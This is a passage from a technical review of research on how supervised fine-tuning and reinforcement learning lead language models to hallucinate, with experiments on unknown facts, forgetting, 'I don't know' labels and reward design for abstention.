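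More demonstrations don't solve this. Even a dataset with every possible sequence of choices would leave out what the expert had been told. Douglas and colleagues add that a larger model trained on the same kind of data has the same flaw, because the model already predicts its data correctly. (A larger model may know more facts, of course, and so have less to guess.)

Ortega and colleagues suggest having the expert respond to the model's own actions. An annotator would read the false birthplace the model gave and write what should come next, such as a correction. This teaches the model not to rely on its earlier statements, but its first answer is still a guess. *RAIL* (2026) reports a similar limit in control tasks, where a teacher with more information than the student corrected the student's own attempts. The corrections helped, but the student still lacked that information. Douglas and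 colleagues instead retrain the model on its own actions with feedback on the results. They prove that repeating this eventually removes the delusion, and small models playing simple games improved as predicted.

Pretraining alone, without any annotators, produces a model that makes false statements. People write web pages using knowledge that isn't on the page, so a model trained on those pages learns to imitate better-informed authors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that, for certain kinds of fact, a calibrated model must hallucinate at some minimum rate. Fine-tuning can make this tendency stronger or weaker, depending on the labels.

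### Skills, context and questions nobody needed to ask

Gao points out that a difference in skill has the same effect as a difference in knowledge, so the information *h* need not be a fact. An annotator who is good at mental arithmetic might write that 23 × 47 is 1,081 without showing any working. A model that could do this with a calculator but not in one step learns to write down a number straight away.

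Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives a more extreme example. A person stacks some blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot can also stack them, but needs ten seconds. It can imitate the person's failures almost perfectly but can't imitate the quick successes at all, so by several natural measures its best imitation is to fail every time. Its owner wants a slow success, which the person never demonstrates.

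Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found something similar in mathematical reasoning in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write one set of solutions unaided and another after seeing a correct solution. They kept 800 correct solutions of each kind, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set.

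| Model | AIME 2024 score | MATH500 score |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| After its own unaided solutions | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| After solutions written with the answer in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

AIME is a difficult school mathematics competition, and MATH500 is an easier test. In a separate sample of 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" an average of 182.5 times per attempt when working unaided, but 8.8 times when it could see a full solution. Kim and colleagues argue that training on the attempts written with a solution in view suppresses the expressions of doubt that help a model detect its mistakes. Those attempts also averaged about 2,000 tokens instead of 12,000, so the loss of ordinary working may explain part of the drop in scores. Both sets came from the same model and every solution was correct, so neither wrong answers nor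 an unfamiliar author caused the drop.

Demonstrations also leave out any information-gathering steps that the demonstrator doesn't need. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes a robot that learns from people how to pick fruit, but has only a camera and no sense of touch. The robot would have to gather more information before picking, but the demonstrations don't show it how.

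For a chatbot, the missing step is often a clarifying question. OpenAI admitted in its announcement that its models usually guessed what a user meant when they should ideally have asked. It also said that the people who wrote the training conversations had played both the user and the assistant. Someone writing both parts already knows what the user means, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. OpenAI didn't draw this connection, and a careful writer could include such questions on purpose, but the set-up makes them easy to forget.

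### Does the remedy have to be reinforcement learning?

Goldberg concludes that developers "must use RL" (reinforcement learning) for questions of knowledge. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers. The model tends to score well when it knows the answer and badly when it makes one up, so the feedback reflects what the model knows even if nobody has measured it.

Reinforcement learning discourages guessing only if wrong answers score lower than abstentions. Suppose a correct birthplace earns 1 point, and a wrong one and an abstention both earn 0. If always answering "United States" is right 40% of the time, it earns 0.4 on average, so reinforcement learning also teaches the model to guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same policy averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and abstaining is better. Goldberg proposes a reward that penalizes wrong answers in this way, and warns that it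 is hard to get right. Schulman doubted that the reward models of the time, which were trained on comparisons, could provide such a reward, because they gave little useful signal of how much more correct one answer was than another.

A reward for abstaining also has no effect if the model never abstains. A problem from Weihs and colleagues shows how imitation can cause this. An agent faces four doors. The first is safe and gives a reward of 1, but opening it takes a code that the agent must find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and the other two each lose the agent 2. A teacher who knows the winning door opens it immediately. The imitator doesn't know which door that is, so it opens one of the three at random and loses 0.67 on average. It never tries the safe door, because the teacher never did. Reinforcement learning then has to undo the habit and find the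 code by chance, so it does worse than it would have without imitation. Goldberg accepts that a model may need some supervised examples of "I don't know" before reinforcement learning can take over.

Supervised labels can also do more than Goldberg allows. The birthplace demonstrations depended only on the annotator's knowledge, but a developer can question the model first and then write labels to match what it knows. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,468 prompts and human-written answers. A helper model split each answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about each factual one. The pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. The helper model then removed the unknown claims, about a fifth of the factual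 ones, and substituted a refusal if too little was left. The training that followed was ordinary SFT.

Becker and colleagues asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Model | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| SFT on the matched answers | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
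| Alibaba's own fine-tuned version | 243 | 6,100 | 60.5% |

Going by the percentages, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Most of the refusals concerned people the ordinary SFT model had made things up about, so the model had learned something about when to abstain, not just how often. However, it also gave only about half as many supported claims. Alibaba's version refused nearly as often and gave more than twice as many supported claims as this model, but its post-training was much more extensive, so we can't tell from the comparison how much reinforcement learning contributed.

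The disagreement with Goldberg is partly about what counts as reinforcement learning. In his note, he includes any method with an external scoring function, so using a helper model to check another model's answers could qualify. Under the usual definition, his claim is too strong, because SFT can teach a model to abstain roughly when it should if someone first measures what that model knows. This measurement has to be repeated for every new model, so Becker and colleagues built separate training sets for the two pretrained models in their study.

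## Do experiments show that fine-tuning on unknown facts causes hallucination?

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can produce two kinds of error. One is guessing, where a model that never learned where an obscure footballer was born may name a town anyway. The other is factual forgetting, where a model that used to place Milan in Italy may start placing it in Greece. Researchers call both hallucination because the user gets a false statement either way.

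The argument is that fine-tuning a model on answers from annotators who know more than it does teaches it to guess. Most of the experiments instead measure how much the model forgets, so they test this argument less directly than the papers' titles suggest.

### Sorting facts by what a model already knows

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) studied PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions built from entries in the Wikidata database.

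They first had to find out which answers the pretrained model could already give. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each of which showed four solved questions of the same kind. For every prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question in total. They used these answers to sort the questions into four categories.

| Category | Test | Example | Share of dataset |
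|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer correct with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Top answer correct with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Top answer never correct, but some random samples are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

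The sorting isn't perfect, because an answer had to match the key exactly. The researchers read 100 answers that didn't match and found that ten were paraphrases or differed from the key only in their level of detail. Still, no fine-tuned version of the model got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right, so the model lacked nearly all of those facts.

They then built training sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying the share of unknown facts while keeping the size and the mix of subjects the same. They trained the model for 50 passes through the data, by which time it reproduced every training answer. The test set shared no people, places or answers with the training set, so it measured how well the model could still use what it had learned in pretraining.

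### Slow learning and early stopping

The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. When training was stopped at that peak, which is called early stopping, leaving the unknown examples out of the training set made almost no difference, so they had done little harm by then.

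The harm appeared as training continued, and it was greater when a larger share of the training examples was unknown. Models trained without the unknown examples lost very little accuracy over the same 50 passes, so the length of training alone doesn't explain the damage.

The worst case was a model trained only on unknown facts, which got 37.5% of the test questions right with early stopping and 25.8% after all 50 passes. The final column below weights each category's change by its number of test questions.

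| Test questions | Early stopping | After 50 passes | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 95.6% | 55.8% | −9.4 points |
| Maybe known | 52.9% | 36.6% | −4.2 points |
| Weakly known | 6.5% | 12.2% | +1.0 points |
| Unknown | 0.6% | 3.2% | +0.9 points |
| All | 37.5% | 25.8% | −11.7 points |

Most of the loss therefore came from questions that the pretrained model had answered correctly with every prompt. The model answered about 980 fewer of these 2,464 questions correctly at the end of fine-tuning than at the early stopping point.

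Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a formula to the accuracy of their models after each pass:

$$
\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u
$$

Here *k* is the number of known examples that the model has fitted, divided by the size of the whole training set, and *u* is the same share for unknown examples. Suppose half the training examples are known and half are unknown, and at the early stopping point the model has fitted 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones. Then *k* = 0.45 and *u* = 0.05, and the formula gives 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8%. After 50 passes the model has fitted all the examples, so *k* and *u* are both 0.5 and the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%. Fitting the remaining known examples adds 0.4 points, and fitting the remaining unknown ones subtracts 3.7.

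The measured accuracies for this mixture were 43.0% and 38.8%. The formula's predictions are both two or three points too low, but its predicted drop of 3.4 points is close to the measured drop of 4.2.

The damage also extended to kinds of question that were not in the training set. The researchers trained models on 12 kinds of question and tested them on seven others, so a model that had learned the locations of unfamiliar places might be asked who founded a company. The formula fitted to these results has coefficients of 3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones, with the same signs as before but smaller magnitudes.

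Early stopping is harder to apply outside an experiment. A general assistant learns many tasks, and each may have a different best stopping point. Longer training can also improve human ratings, as it did when InstructGPT was fine-tuned on demonstrations.

### Filtering and relabelling

A developer can instead leave out the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta did something similar for Llama 3 by keeping its instruction data in line with what the pretrained model knew. But keeping only the best-known facts makes a model less accurate on facts it knows less well. Models trained on highly known examples got 60.1% of the maybe-known test questions right, compared with 69.9% for models trained on maybe-known examples. The models trained on maybe-known examples did just as well on the highly known questions. Training on facts that the model only sometimes retrieves seems to make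 retrieval more reliable.

The researchers also tried keeping the unknown questions and changing their labels to "I don't know". They used the half-and-half training set and early stopping.

| Labels on unknown examples | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

Relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers and about a sixth of the right ones. After 50 passes, the model trained on relabelled data was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, the same as at the early stopping point, although it answered slightly fewer. The table also shows that, even with early stopping, the model trained on correct answers answered every question and got most of them wrong, although it had kept most of its knowledge.

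### How models answer unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest that when a model doesn't know the answers to some fine-tuning examples and can't fit them one by one, it reduces its loss by learning a single "blind guess" for all of them. The guess is the answer, or mixture of answers, with the lowest average loss over those examples, like the mixture of countries in the birthplace calculation. The model should then give the same guess for new questions that are equally unfamiliar.

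Researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In a second, they were half B and half C, while the answers to familiar questions stayed evenly spread. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C.

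The researchers ran a more realistic version of the experiment on TriviaQA, a test with short written answers. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and called a question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then trained three models.

| Training labels | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | Mostly gave false answers |
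| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | Mostly abstained |
| As many "I don't know" labels, but not matched to familiarity | Abstained no more than on familiar questions |

The training data for the second and third rows contained equal numbers of abstentions, so the number of abstentions can't explain the difference in results. The third row supports Schulman's point that cloning alone doesn't teach a model when to express uncertainty. In the second row, the labels depended on what the model knew, and the model learned when to abstain.

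All three models had been fine-tuned, however. Comparing them shows that the labels on unfamiliar examples control how a model responds to unfamiliar questions. It doesn't show that correct labels made guessing more common than in the pretrained model, which also makes up answers when its prompt contains a few example questions with answers.

The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning. Both reward schemes gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining scored −3 under the first scheme and 0 under the second. A random guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points, so guessing was better than abstaining under the first scheme but worse under the second. As questions became less familiar, the model trained under the first scheme guessed more and the one trained under the second abstained more. Both started from a model that already abstained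 about half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA, so the reward could strengthen an existing behaviour.

### Reward models that guess

A reward model can also learn to guess. Suppose an annotator with an encyclopedia marks a biography of an obscure painter as accurate. A reward model with no information about the painter can't link the high score to the biography's accuracy. If most of the unfamiliar examples in its training data have high scores, it learns to score unfamiliar claims highly, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to make more of them.

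Kang and colleagues argue that a reward model does more damage by scoring too high than too low, because a score that is too low only discourages claims that the model can't assess. They built a "conservative" reward model that tends to score low. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries, and generated samples from it. They checked the samples with FActScore, an automatic tool that splits a text into claims and looks each one up, and gave each sample 2 points per true claim and minus 3 per false one. They then trained the reward model on these scores, starting from the same pretrained Llama. On subjects unfamiliar to this Llama, the samples were mostly false and got low scores, so the reward model learned to give low scores to unfamiliar material.

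For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on GPT-3.5's answers, which could include facts that Llama hadn't learned. This reward model greatly overestimated the accuracy of unfamiliar text. They then used each of the two reward models for reinforcement learning on the same prompts.

| Training method | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
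| RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two models trained by reinforcement learning produced about the same number of true claims, so the improvement came from making fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the SFT model described a furry yellow dog who lived with a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative rewards described it as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but nearly correct.

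Caution about unfamiliar claims may not be the only reason for the improvement. The conservative reward model also had an advantage because it was trained on text similar to what it later scored, whereas the standard one was trained on another model's output.

### Similar names and forgotten facts

Gekhman and colleagues left open why a model loses answers it used to give. The fact might be gone from its parameters, or still there but harder to retrieve, and they counted both cases as hallucination. Kaplan, Gekhman and others took up the question in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (April 2026), which attributes the loss to interference between similar facts.

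In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known questions and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known questions. Accuracy rose to 93% during the first pass or two through the data, as the model learned the format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. A model trained only on the known questions stayed at about 96%. On two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, final accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower with ordinary SFT than with training on known facts alone.

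Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible explanations. SFT might teach a model to answer regardless of what it knows, new facts might use up limited storage, or new facts might disturb similar old ones. To distinguish between these, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In both cases, the question format, countries and training procedure were the same, and the model learned all the invented facts.

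After the model was trained on a million invented facts, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names and by 0 to 4 points when they had random identifiers. If the model had run out of storage, the two drops should have been similar. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented or random ones made little difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with realistic names and by about 4 with random identifiers.

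In another test, they mixed random pieces into the invented names that resembled real ones, to see whether the model forgot more when the invented names were more similar to real city names. They measured similarity as the cosine between the untrained model's vectors for the invented names and for real cities, where 1 means two vectors point the same way.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost after 10,000 facts |
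|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Forgetting rose at every step. The similarity was there before any fine-tuning, so training didn't create the pattern.

### An associative memory

Kaplan and colleagues explain these results by treating the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, which retrieves an answer from the vector for a name. Let **k**ₓ be the vector for subject *x*, such as Milan, and **u**ᵧ the output direction for answer *y*, such as Italy. The memory is a matrix *W* that adds up all the stored pairs, and the score of an answer is

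$$
s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x, \qquad W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top
$$

where *f*(*x*) is the stored answer for *x*. The model gives the answer with the highest score. One small training step on a new subject *j* with answer *a* changes the score of *y* for an old subject *h* by

$$
\delta_y(h) = \eta\, \langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \cdot \langle k_j,\, k_h \rangle
$$

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how much two vectors overlap. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score for Bergadena. It also raises Greece's score for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two names' vectors. If the overlap is 0.7, Greece's score rises 70% as much for Milan as for Bergadena. One such increase rarely matters, but thousands can raise a wrong country's score for Milan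 above Italy's.

The same account predicts that a model loses a fact more easily when it only slightly favors that fact over competing answers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from its level before fine-tuning by about 21 points on maybe-known facts and about 13 points on highly known ones.

The account correctly predicts the order of the results but not their size. Its formula for forgetting depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. With an average similarity of 0.45, a million random identifiers give a total of at least 200,000. The total for ten thousand name-like places can't exceed 10,000, even with complete overlap. The random identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the name-like places caused a drop of 10. The raw similarity scores probably overstate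 the overlap that matters, since a language model's vectors often share a common direction whatever they represent. Kaplan and colleagues use the theory only to predict orderings.

### Two ways to protect old facts

Training only part of the network can help when a developer wants to teach a format but no new facts. A language model alternates between attention layers, which draw information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers, which hold much of its factual knowledge. Updating only the attention layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model taught it the question format and almost none of the new facts. On the two larger models, this was not enough to prevent forgetting, and the researchers had to train only one component within the attention layers.

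They recommend self-distillation when the developer wants the model to learn the new facts. The developer first trains the model for one pass on known questions and saves a frozen copy. The developer then continues training on all the questions, with a penalty, similar to the one in RLHF, for moving away from the copy's output probabilities.

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered |
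|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| SFT on known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Methods that limit changes to the parameters, including LoRA, did much worse, keeping between 80% and 83% of the held-out facts at their best settings. They limit the size of all changes alike, whereas the penalty on outputs targets the changes that move probability between competing answers. In a related test, applying the penalty to only the copy's 76 most probable tokens protected old facts about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, but applying it to 76 random tokens didn't help.

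The researchers also tried ordinary training data. They fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model, and tested it on related facts it had known before. With ordinary SFT, accuracy ended 7.4 points below the best level any run had reached. The gap was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. An AI judge rated the self-distilled model's answers about as highly as those from ordinary SFT, and the attention-only model's answers slightly lower.

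This is useful evidence that forgetting happens outside artificial fact lists, but the numbers are small. The test had 229 questions, so 7.4 points is about 17 of them. Ordinary SFT lost only 2.6 points, or six questions, when measured from the start of training instead of the peak. Ordinary SFT reached that peak after its third pass, so stopping there would have avoided the loss.

### What changes inside the model

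Training on unknown facts can also change how a model processes a question. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. They further pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about roughly 2,000 of these people, so they could directly control which facts it had been trained on. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about all four types of fact, using unknown people for one type and known people for the other three.

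Average accuracy on known people fell from 54% to 25% for the type of fact taught with unknown people. It fell much less for the other types, and from 19.9% to 16.4% on a separate set of real facts. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained on real facts instead.

The mix of known and unknown facts within each type of fact mattered more than the total number of unknown facts. A small batch of unknown birth years did far more damage when the training set contained no known birth years than when it contained many. A company could easily create this situation by writing demonstrations about a new product line, because every fact of that kind is new to the model.

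Just before answering, the fine-tuned models attended less to the person's name, and accuracy fell along with attention. Penalising changes in the attention layers' output reduced the damage. Dang and colleagues also found a simpler remedy: ending training with some known examples. With 20% known examples at the end, a model otherwise trained entirely on unknown facts performed nearly as well as one trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples through the training set helped less.

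The harm spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. For example, a model trained on questions about whether unknown people's birth years were odd would tend to do worse when asked whether a birth year was even than when asked a thoroughly reworded question about odd years. Across all the reasoning tasks, performance fell by 16.6% on questions with similar words but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on questions with different words but the same meaning.

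In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people. As the model began to learn facts about these people, it also began to make confident false predictions about people it had never seen. It was still less confident about them than about the people in its data, which suggests that its internal probabilities held some information about what it knew.

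Fine-tuning on new people then damaged the old knowledge within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. Mixing in old biographies helped the old knowledge recover but didn't prevent the initial fall. But fine-tuning on rarely seen people from the original data raised accuracy on such people from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning. A much simpler network with no attention layers showed the same forgetting, so Zucchet and colleagues attribute it mostly to the feed-forward layers. Results from Kaplan and colleagues support this, since training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model.

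The difference may come from the tasks. Zucchet and colleagues kept training their model to complete biographies, a task for which it already used names. Dang and colleagues taught theirs to answer a type of question for which every name was unknown. As in the birthplace calculation, the model could then reduce its loss by learning which answers are common, regardless of the name. Guessing this way would make its answers worse for people it had already learned about. If this explanation is right, guessing can be one cause of forgetting.

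The experiments also differ in when the model forgets old facts, which affects whether early stopping helps. In the Google and Qwen experiments, the models lost old facts as they learned new ones, which left a safe period at the start. In the experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, the model got worse at recalling old facts before it learned the new ones, so early stopping would have come too late. However, their model was tiny, and without the replayed biographies, its fine-tuning data contained nothing familiar.

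### Do the findings conflict?

Kaplan and colleagues think their results with random identifiers are hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural explanation. A model that learns a million facts about random identifiers gets as much practice at answering questions about unknown things as one that learns a million facts about name-like places. If this practice alone destroyed old knowledge, both models should have lost about the same amount.

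This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't test the argument about guessing. The pretrained model could answer every held-out question in their test, whichever prompt it was given. A model that has learned to answer every question, whether or not it knows the answer, can still get full marks on such a test. To detect guessing, a test has to include questions that the model can't answer, as Kang and colleagues' TriviaQA test did.

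| | Guessing | Factual forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Could the model answer before? | No | Yes |
| What goes wrong | It answers when it should abstain | It loses a correct answer |
| What the experiments varied | Labels and rewards for unfamiliar questions | Share of unknown facts, length of training, similarity of names |
| Remedies tested | "I don't know" labels, rewards that favour abstaining | Early stopping, filtering, partial training, self-distillation |

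Of these remedies, only "I don't know" labels teach the model to abstain when someone asks about an unfamiliar town. Self-distillation may preserve the fact that Milan is in Italy, but it keeps the model close to a copy that was itself trained only on questions followed by answers. Filtering out unknown facts also leaves only examples with answers. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, "I don't know" labels reduced wrong answers and stopped the loss of accuracy from long training, perhaps because the model no longer had new facts to store.

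A more direct test of the behavioural argument would be to ask the models trained on random identifiers about identifiers they had never seen. If they named a country every time, they would have learned to guess while forgetting almost nothing.

### Learning from a stronger model

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style without gaining its knowledge. In automatic tests, they closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data didn't cover well, and their accuracy on factual questions began to fall as they were trained on more imitation data.

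The result fits Schulman's prediction, but the experiment can't show that unknown facts caused the fall in accuracy. The researchers did not sort the answers by what each smaller model already knew, and the fall could come from guessing, forgetting or general damage to the model.

Gekhman and colleagues describe a cleaner comparison by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a model either on answers that a pretrained model wrote alone or on answers it wrote with the help of retrieved texts. The second set of answers was better informed but led to a less factual model. Gekhman and colleagues attribute this to the new facts that the retrieved texts introduced.

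### Model size and task

Most of the detailed results come from models with 44 million to 8 billion parameters. Dang and colleagues report that their main findings also held for a model with 32 billion. None of the experiments used a leading model from 2026. A larger model has learned more facts, so fewer of an annotator's answers would be new to it. The associative-memory formula also predicts less interference when a model's vectors have more dimensions. The smaller losses in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models fit that prediction, but three models from two families are too few to extrapolate from.

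The tasks are narrow as well. Most of the questions have a single answer of a few words, which makes it practical to test what a model knows by asking each one 170 times. A demonstration of several paragraphs may contain dozens of facts, some known and some not, along with advice and reasoning that fit neither category. Real data also contains a smaller share of unknown facts than the worst cases in these experiments. In the human-written answers that Becker and colleagues checked, about a fifth of the factual claims were unknown to the model. Few developers would train on those answers for 50 passes.

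## How can fine-tuning teach a model to admit what it does not know?

"I don't know" labels teach a model when to abstain only if they match what that model knows, which an annotator can't see.

The training signal therefore has to include a measurement of what the model knows. Developers can measure this before training, by questioning the model and writing labels based on the results, or during training, by scoring the model's answers.

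### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, questioned the model first. Their method has four steps:

1. The pretrained model answers every training question once.
2. A program compares each answer with the key. Questions with a matching answer go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
3. After the correct answer to each question, the program adds a line asking whether the model is sure, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain one.
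4. The developer runs ordinary SFT on the result.

Checking one answer per question only roughly measures what a model knows. A question the model would get right 60% of the time has a 40% chance of being labeled "I am unsure". The main version of the method also keeps the correct answer where the model didn't know it, so it still trains the model on unknown facts, although a single pass through the data probably limited the forgetting. A variant replaces those answers with the statement of uncertainty.

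Zhang and colleagues measured the result by average precision. They ranked a model's answers from most to least confident, noted at each correct answer what share of the answers up to that point were correct, and averaged those shares. A model with two correct and two wrong answers scores 100% if it is more confident in the correct ones and 42% if it is more confident in the wrong ones.

| Test questions | Model | Ordinary SFT | R-Tuning |
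|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, subjects seen in training | LLaMA 13B | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | LLaMA 7B | 78.1% | 74.6% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | LLaMA 13B | 64.1% | 77.3% |
| MMLU, subjects seen in training | LLaMA 13B | 51.9% | 68.9% |
| MMLU, new subjects | OpenLLaMA 3B | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, new subjects | LLaMA 13B | 67.4% | 77.4% |

ParaRel consists of short factual questions. The largest model gained a lot on three of the four tests, but the smaller ones sometimes did worse on new subjects. Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over from one task to another, but the results are too mixed to fully support that claim.

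They also tried sorting the questions without an answer key. The model answered each question ten times, and a program measured how much the answers varied by their entropy:

$$
u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j
$$

where *p*ⱼ is the share of the ten attempts that gave answer *j*. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy got "I am unsure". This version had higher average precision than the original in eight of 12 comparisons. It has two obvious weaknesses, though. A model that repeats the same false answer ten times counts as certain, and half of the questions always count as uncertain, however much the model knows.

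Models trained with R-Tuning refused 87–99% of questions with no good answer, such as those based on a false premise or an invented concept, compared with 1–35% for ordinary SFT. But recognising a bad question is a different task from recognising a gap in one's knowledge, a distinction that *I-CALM* (2026) draws in its review of this research. For example, a model could learn to refuse questions about the diet of an invented animal and still guess the birthplace of an obscure footballer, which is a real fact that it doesn't know.

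### How Meta probed Llama 3

Meta used a similar measurement on a much larger scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that fine-tuning should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge, and describes a procedure that needs no annotator.

Llama 3 receives a passage from its own pretraining data, writes a factual question about it, and answers the question several times. It then grades each answer separately for correctness and for how informative it is, using the passage as a reference. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes the training label.

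Grading answers for informativeness lets the method target confident falsehoods and not vague answers. Repeated sampling also makes the labels less dependent on luck than R-Tuning's single attempt. But the pretraining text can itself be wrong, in which case a correct answer fails the check. Meta added a small set of labelled data for sensitive topics on which false or contradictory statements are common. Its account of the method gives no figures for how much the refusals helped, so Llama 3 is stronger evidence that a large developer thought probing worthwhile than that probing works.

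### Training on the model's own answers

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, kept unfamiliar facts out of the training data by having the model write the answers. Their pilot study found that better-informed demonstrations can make a model less factual, and that the effect was much larger with comparisons. They trained Llama 2 7B to prefer biographies it had written using retrieved documents over those it had written alone. In the preferred biographies, 55% of claims were supported, against 39% for the model alone. After training, only 23.5% of claims in the model's own biographies were supported, and the average number of false claims rose from 22 to 35. When the model wrote both biographies unaided and an automatic fact-checker picked the better one, the share of supported claims rose to 41.6%.

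The full method starts from 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. A model first sorts the instructions into those that call for facts, such as "Give me a brief history of coffee", and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. The non-factual instructions keep their human answers. For each factual instruction, the pretrained model is given five similar instructions with human answers, then writes ten answers of its own, which replace the human one. Direct preference optimization then uses ordinary comparisons of helpfulness for all instructions and adds comparisons of accuracy for the factual ones.

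| Llama 2 70B after | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Average share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| SFT with its own answers to factual requests | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |
| Human SFT, then ordinary comparisons | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Both stages of FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

An AI judge preferred FLAME's answers to those from ordinary two-stage training 51.2% of the time, so the gain in accuracy did not measurably reduce helpfulness. Still, more than half of the claims were false. A biography that the model wrote alone contains no facts new to it, but it does contain the model's usual guesses. As with self-distillation, training keeps the model close to what it already produces. When Lin and colleagues asked about a little-known actress, the final model gave a shorter answer with fewer errors. That is useful, but the method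 has no step that teaches the model to say it doesn't know.

### When does abstaining pay?

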